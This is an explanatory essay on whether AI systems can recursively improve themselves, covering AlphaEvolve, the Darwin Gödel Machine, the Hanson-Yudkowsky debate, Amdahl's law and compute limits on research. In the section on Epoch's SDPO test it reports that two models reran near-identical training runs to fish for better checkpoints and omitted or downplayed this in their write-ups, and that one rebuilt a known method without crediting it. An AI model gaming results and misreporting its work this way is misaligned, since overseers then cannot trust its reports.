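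People can sometimes understand what AlphaEvolve finds, even though the search did not depend on their understanding it. For Google's data centers, it found a formula for choosing which machine should run a job. If the job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory. Another machine scores about −10 if the job would use 90% of its free processor capacity and 10% of its free memory, so the first machine gets the job. The last two terms penalize imbalance, which makes sense because a machine with plenty of memory but no free processor capacity cannot take more work. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They preferred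 it to a method based on reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

Human understanding remained most important in the scoring function, because a search can find an answer without explaining it, but someone still has to know what a good answer is. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding objectives that would lead it to valid solutions.

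AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company uses it to help design its next generation of AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken a team months.

### Insight or guided variation?

When a language model edits its own scaffold, the edit is not a random mutation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes AlphaEvolve's creative changes to the algorithms and mathematics its models had read in training. This knowledge makes the search far more efficient. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score with only 80 children, and random changes to characters could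 hardly have done the same.

Language models can also make the coordinated changes that evolution cannot. When one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gave itself a better editing tool, it changed the tool's description, code and input checks, and wrote new tests. Several of these changes would have been useless or harmful alone. This goes well beyond what an optimizing compiler does. It fits Yudkowsky's second epoch of understanding, in which an AI changes code according to what it believes the code is for.

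The best evidence on the other side is the version without an archive. It used the same language models to diagnose faults and write improvements, but it accepted every child that could still edit code, whatever its score. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. If the models had understood which changes would help, their edits should have added up to much more without selection. (Removing the archive also made it harder to recover from a bad change, so this version may understate how good the average edit was.)

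Even in the full system, only 51% of the child agents could still edit code. The agents also implemented the same idea in quite different ways. One version of the new editing tool could replace every occurrence of a piece of text in a file, while another replaced text only if it occurred exactly once. The agent with the stricter version became the ancestor of many later improvements. Zhang and colleagues observe that such differences can greatly affect performance, and the system found out which version worked by testing them.

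"Guided variation" therefore describes these systems better than "insight" does. On Yudkowsky's scale of binding, the models had a manipulative grasp of a single tool, because they could start from what the tool should do and write the code for it. Their grasp of the whole agent was hardly even predictive, because they could not reliably foresee whether a change would raise the agent's score. Human engineers differ from them only in degree, since engineers also test their ideas and are often wrong.

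Researchers could measure this more directly by asking a model to rank proposed changes before running them, then comparing its ranking with the results. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores the related possibility of self-improvement without benchmark tests. The method keeps the language model fixed and relies on the scaffold being code, which can be inspected before it runs. Inspection can show how a change works, but it does not establish that the agent has become more capable, a limitation noted in the paper.

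### Weak or strong self-improvement?

Gradient descent is weak self-improvement by the 2002 definitions, because the update rule that does the improving never changes. AlphaEvolve is also mostly weak self-improvement, since its discoveries usually go into other programs. But it also improves some of the instructions it gives its own language models, and Novikov and colleagues found that it did worse without this feature.

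The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the improver. The process is weak if the improver is the language model, which stays the same while the scaffold gets better, but strong if it is the whole agent, including the scaffold, because each improved agent writes the next change.

The version in which the starting agent made every change helps separate these effects. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the improvement therefore required no improvement in the agent making the changes. The rest suggests some feedback, with better agents making better changes. The share of child agents that could still edit code also suggests this, since it was 51% in the full system and 33% when the starting agent made every change.

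Whether that feedback could continue is uncertain. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. The paper hypothesizes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set even when the model is frozen, and it proposes an experiment that would vary only the scaffold. It compares the model to a worker's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where a new tool can let the same hands make new things, including further tools. If the hypothesis is right, a frozen model does not by itself make self-revision weak. If it is wrong, these agents are in Yudkowsky's second epoch of self-improvement, where more computing power finds more improvements but only of limited kinds.

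Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the program that trains their language model. A successful rewrite would produce a model better at proposing changes, so the process would be strong whether the improver was the model or the whole agent. They did not try this, because training such a model takes too much computation.

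## Is understanding code what limits self-improvement?

The cost of computation kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from retraining their own language model, so the work did not test whether they understood the training program well enough to improve it. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if a lack of understanding is what limits self-improvement, so that an AI with more understanding improves faster. His critics have named several other factors that might limit it first.

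### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson proposed accumulated knowledge as the limiting factor. In November 2008 he began a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. For example, a better compiler speeds up a chip-design program, which leads to faster chips, which speed up the compiler. UberTool keeps its best improvements to itself and uses them to make more, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

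Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community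 of makers and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs should escape that need if Engelbart could not.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. By his 2002 distinction, Engelbart's team achieved only weak self-improvement. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document faster, but it doesn't make the engineer any cleverer at thinking of the next tool. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams do.

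In 2017 Yudkowsky found support for his side in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules and none of the strategy that people had developed over centuries, and within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players. In Go, at least, a good learning method could replace a great deal of accumulated knowledge. But a program can generate all the experience it needs in Go because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, and AI research has neither.

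Language models fit Hanson's view better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better training text and better model recipes between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe, including the model's architecture and training settings. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text had cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

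If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the improvement therefore came from outside the model's source code. Preparing text takes software, but someone also has to judge which text is worth learning from. The recipes were collections of small tweaks from many groups, much as Hanson would have expected. But Patel and Han worked at a tiny scale by industry standards, and better recipes may matter more in large models.

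Even so, Hanson's conclusion that no small group could pull ahead does not hold. In a few months, developers can train one network on a large part of what humanity has written, and then copy the network. A small group can therefore use knowledge that took a whole economy to produce.

### Sixty kinds of work

J. Storrs Hall returned to the subject in *Self-Improving AI: An Analysis* (2007). By then critics called the belief that an AI could keep learning and improving itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy." Attempts to build such an AI had failed for half a century. Hall contrasted these failures with the optimists' argument that a working system would create a feedback loop. The obstacle he had raised in his reply on the codic cortex applies here too, since an AI trying to redesign itself has to compete with specialists in thousands of techniques.

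Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has listed over sixty tasks done at a leading AI company, only some of which are programming. It groups the tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

One reply is that an AI would have broader expertise than human researchers. A commenter made this argument to Paul Christiano in 2022. An AI good enough to contribute to neural network research, the commenter said, would presumably know neuroscience, chip design and compilers about equally well, and could combine them in a single project to make AI perhaps a hundred times more efficient. Christiano did not think combining fields was a "silver bullet". He expected such designs to bring modest, hard-won gains, with people developing them gradually at first and AI later doing so somewhat faster.

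So far, Christiano looks closer to the truth about the gains, while the commenter looks closer about the knowledge. Current models know something about nearly every technique Hall had in mind, and a company can run thousands of copies of them. But knowing about sixty tasks doesn't mean they can do all sixty. If AI does fifty-nine, people still have to do the last one, and the longer that takes, the more it slows the whole process.

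### If coding took no time at all

The limit that Kwa's formula put on faster coding at Anthropic also applies to research in general. If understanding and writing code takes up a share *s* of a project's time, making that work instant speeds up the project by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about speeding up part of a calculation. For a project of 100 days with *s* = 0.3, instant coding saves 30 days and leaves 70, a speedup of 1.43. With *s* = 0.8, it leaves 20 days, a speedup of 5. These are the largest speedups that better coding can give if the rest of the work stays the same.

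Real improvements are smaller. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot, and it compared two AI models, not working with AI against working without it. The task was also nearly all code, and the program's running time was easy to measure.

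If the same speedup applied to all the code work in a project and to nothing else, the effect on the whole would be much smaller:

| Share of time spent on code | Code work 1.8 times as fast | Code work 10 times as fast | Code work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| *s* = 0.8 | 1.55 | 3.57 | 5 |

Speeding up coding also shrinks its share of the total time, which leaves less to gain from further speedups. With *s* = 0.8, a tenfold speedup cuts the 80 days of coding to 8, so coding now takes up 8 of 28 days, or 29%. With *s* = 0.3, it takes up 3 of 73 days, or 4%. Understanding code could therefore be the main limit on an AI's progress one year and hardly matter the next, because the AI had become so good at it.

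Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers, and most predicted that an AI able to solve the existing tests of engineering skill would speed up the field significantly. That prediction makes sense only if engineering takes a large share of the time. The researchers also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

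A comment on the newsletter Import AI argues that even in the pessimistic case, where AI keeps getting better at engineering but never has major insights, some companies would become much faster and more efficient. According to the comment, people would probably also do their remaining work better. For example, researchers who no longer write code might choose their experiments more carefully. Amdahl's law leaves out this adjustment because it assumes that every project needs the same mixture of work as before.

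### Experiments need computers

Much of the remaining time goes to experiments, which need computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

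The two claims are compatible because a company uses computers both to train the models it releases and to find out how to train them. A better algorithm reduces the computation needed to train a released model, but researchers may have to test many worse algorithms to discover it.

Progress in predicting text can reveal little about progress in general capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The difference came from later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is scored on its performance. By contrast, METR estimates that in 2026 OpenAI's models were improving at text prediction four to ten times as fast as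 in 2022–2025 without a comparable acceleration in their capabilities, and researchers still disagree about why.

Economists have a simple way to describe work that needs both researchers and computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labor here includes the work of AI. Ten times as much labor on the same computers makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no upper limit on the speedup, because it assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce compute to some extent, for instance by designing smaller experiments. But to double the rate of progress without more compute, a company needs about 3.5 times the labor. If its research compute doubles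 as well, twice the labor is enough.

This matters for how to read METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra gives labor and compute equal weight, so she squares these numbers to get a four- to ninefold speedup in labor. Allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up, she guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

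Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the company's response. When researchers get faster, the company has more reason to buy computers for their experiments. Once he counts this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments.

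Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about how much AI is contributing, but in both accounts fast researchers soon need more computers. An AI that understood its code perfectly would face the same problem, because it could write the program for an experiment in a second but might then have to wait a week for the result.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation experiments need, so an AI that improves them can do more research with the same chips. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44.

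Small-scale testing works less well if an idea shows its value only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of the computation in a small training run but 75% in one that is 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested it only at small scale might drop it. Davidson, who works at Forethought, accepts that such ideas make runaway improvement on fixed hardware less likely. But he thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the available scale doesn't change much in that time.

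Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a more formal attempt to answer this question. In his model, AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. Runaway progress on fixed hardware requires both to improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other. He finds that the first is probably improving fast enough and that the second is very close to the threshold. Progress ran away in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency mattered more than everything else in the model combined. By these estimates, an AI that learned to do every research task, including all the programming, could still fail to produce runaway progress because it needed too much compute for each task.

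### Inventing a training method

More compute does not help a researcher who has no ideas worth testing. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent methods as well as program them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch's researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a problem that a team of people had recently solved. Each model had to develop a new technique for the later stages of training, starting from a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to choose their own ideas, program them, analyze the results and decide when to stop.

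The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen. SDPO lets a model learn from its own mistakes. After failing a programming problem, for instance, the model receives feedback such as an error message, which usually lets it identify the parts of its answer that were wrong. Training then pushes the model to answer as it would have with the message, even when the message is absent.

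Neither AI found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older techniques. In Epoch's full report on the test, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models then exaggerated their results. As they ran out of ideas, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, so luck looked like progress. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the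 benefit of using it.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore lacked more than ideas, because even with the right one they could not get a delicate method to work as well as its inventors had.

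SDPO is only one method, so the sample is small. It was also a demanding test, because SDPO had worked, while most ideas that human researchers try do not. Owen and Bye also note that these models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes to a similar conclusion from a different kind of test. It points out that most evaluations use narrow tasks with easily verified results, unlike much of AI research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes two case studies. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work and asked the original authors to judge what the agents produced. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

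An agent can program a whole study and still reach conclusions that experts in the subject would not accept, which is the clearest evidence that skill with code is not enough.

Whether the evidence also counts against Yudkowsky depends on what he meant by understanding. Holonic understanding was supposed to cover everything from single instructions to the purpose of the whole system. An AI that had it would know *why* a training method works, and so would have some idea of what to try next. On that reading, Sol and Fable 5 failed because they had only the lowest and easiest part of this understanding, fluency with code. This defense is fair to the 2002 paper, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because any failure to invent something can then count as a failure to understand. To have content, the claim has to predict something we wouldn't already expect from ordinary skill at research.

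### Could understanding replace experiments?

An AI that understands learning better might need fewer experiments. Researchers run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so someone who could foresee the results would not need to run as many. The arguments from compute and from Amdahl's law both leave this out, because they treat the rest of the research as fixed.

This has already happened on a small scale. Developers used to find a good learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, largely by trial, and the best value changed as networks grew. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how to set up a network so that the best value stays nearly the same at any width. They then tuned a network with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. All the tuning used about 7% of the compute needed for one full training run.

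In the earlier example of a 100-day project, code takes 30 days and experiments take 70, so instant coding makes the project 1.43 times as fast. If a better theory also raises the share of ideas that work from one in fifty to one in ten, researchers test about ten ideas for each success instead of fifty. The experiments then take 14 days, and the whole project is about seven times as fast. If code took 80 days and experiments 20, the same two changes would make the project 25 times as fast. An AI that can tell which programs are worth writing can therefore exceed the limit of 1/(1 − *s*), which applies to an AI that only reads and writes programs quickly.

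The evidence so far modestly supports this reply. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than its predecessor, so better models seem to waste fewer attempts. But those attempts were programs that took little compute to run and could be scored automatically. In Epoch's test, where each attempt meant training a model, the agents used part of their budget to repeat runs they had identified as uninformative.

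Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over runaway software progress rests on weaker data than most people realize and that experiments are the best way to improve it. One experiment could repeat Epoch's test with budgets of 3,000, 1,000 and 300 hours of processor time, using human methods that no model has seen. The agents would have to predict the result of each training run before starting it. If understanding can replace experiments, better models should lose less as the budget shrinks, and their predictions should be right more often. A model that only programs faster would use up its budget sooner and do no better. The researchers should also try the winning methods in much larger models, where lucky results would disappear, along with gains that the agent had observed without knowing what they depended on.

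Even with a positive result, we would not know what the AI had understood. Yang and colleagues succeeded by analyzing how networks learn in general rather than by examining one network's code. An AI could do the same and become very good at designing successors while knowing little about itself.

### Soares's revision

Nate Soares gave up part of the original claim in his 2022 exchange with Christiano. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left people far behind, and he wrote that this, rather than "expect seed AI", was the important conclusion of the argument about recursive self-improvement. The change over the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic abilities before it did much to improve itself.

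This is a generous reading of the early texts. Yudkowsky's *Plan to Singularity* set a date for a seed AI, and the 2002 paper recommended the approach because other routes to AI looked harder. Soares still expects rapid improvement, but he doesn't base that expectation on an AI understanding its own code. He bases it on a threshold like the one our ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not. Our ancestors crossed it without anyone having to understand a brain.

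Soares guessed that an AI would probably modify itself to some extent. If it did not, he would conclude that its mind was too messy for the gains to be worth the trouble. He also thought the field was not heading toward the clean designs that make self-improvement easier to start, so self-improvement might become important only after the most dangerous period had passed.

The companies describe their systems in much the same way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI has many techniques for particular abilities, so from afar it may look like traditional software. According to Pachocki, these techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a network to predict an enormous amount of text.

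This complicates Soares's contrast between clean and opaque designs. An AI can already read the training program and propose changes to it, but the resulting network is opaque, and it holds the abilities Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to redesign. An AI that became good enough at research might eventually replace such a network with a mind it could read. Self-understanding would then come only after the AI was already powerful, whereas Yudkowsky had counted on it to make a weak AI powerful.
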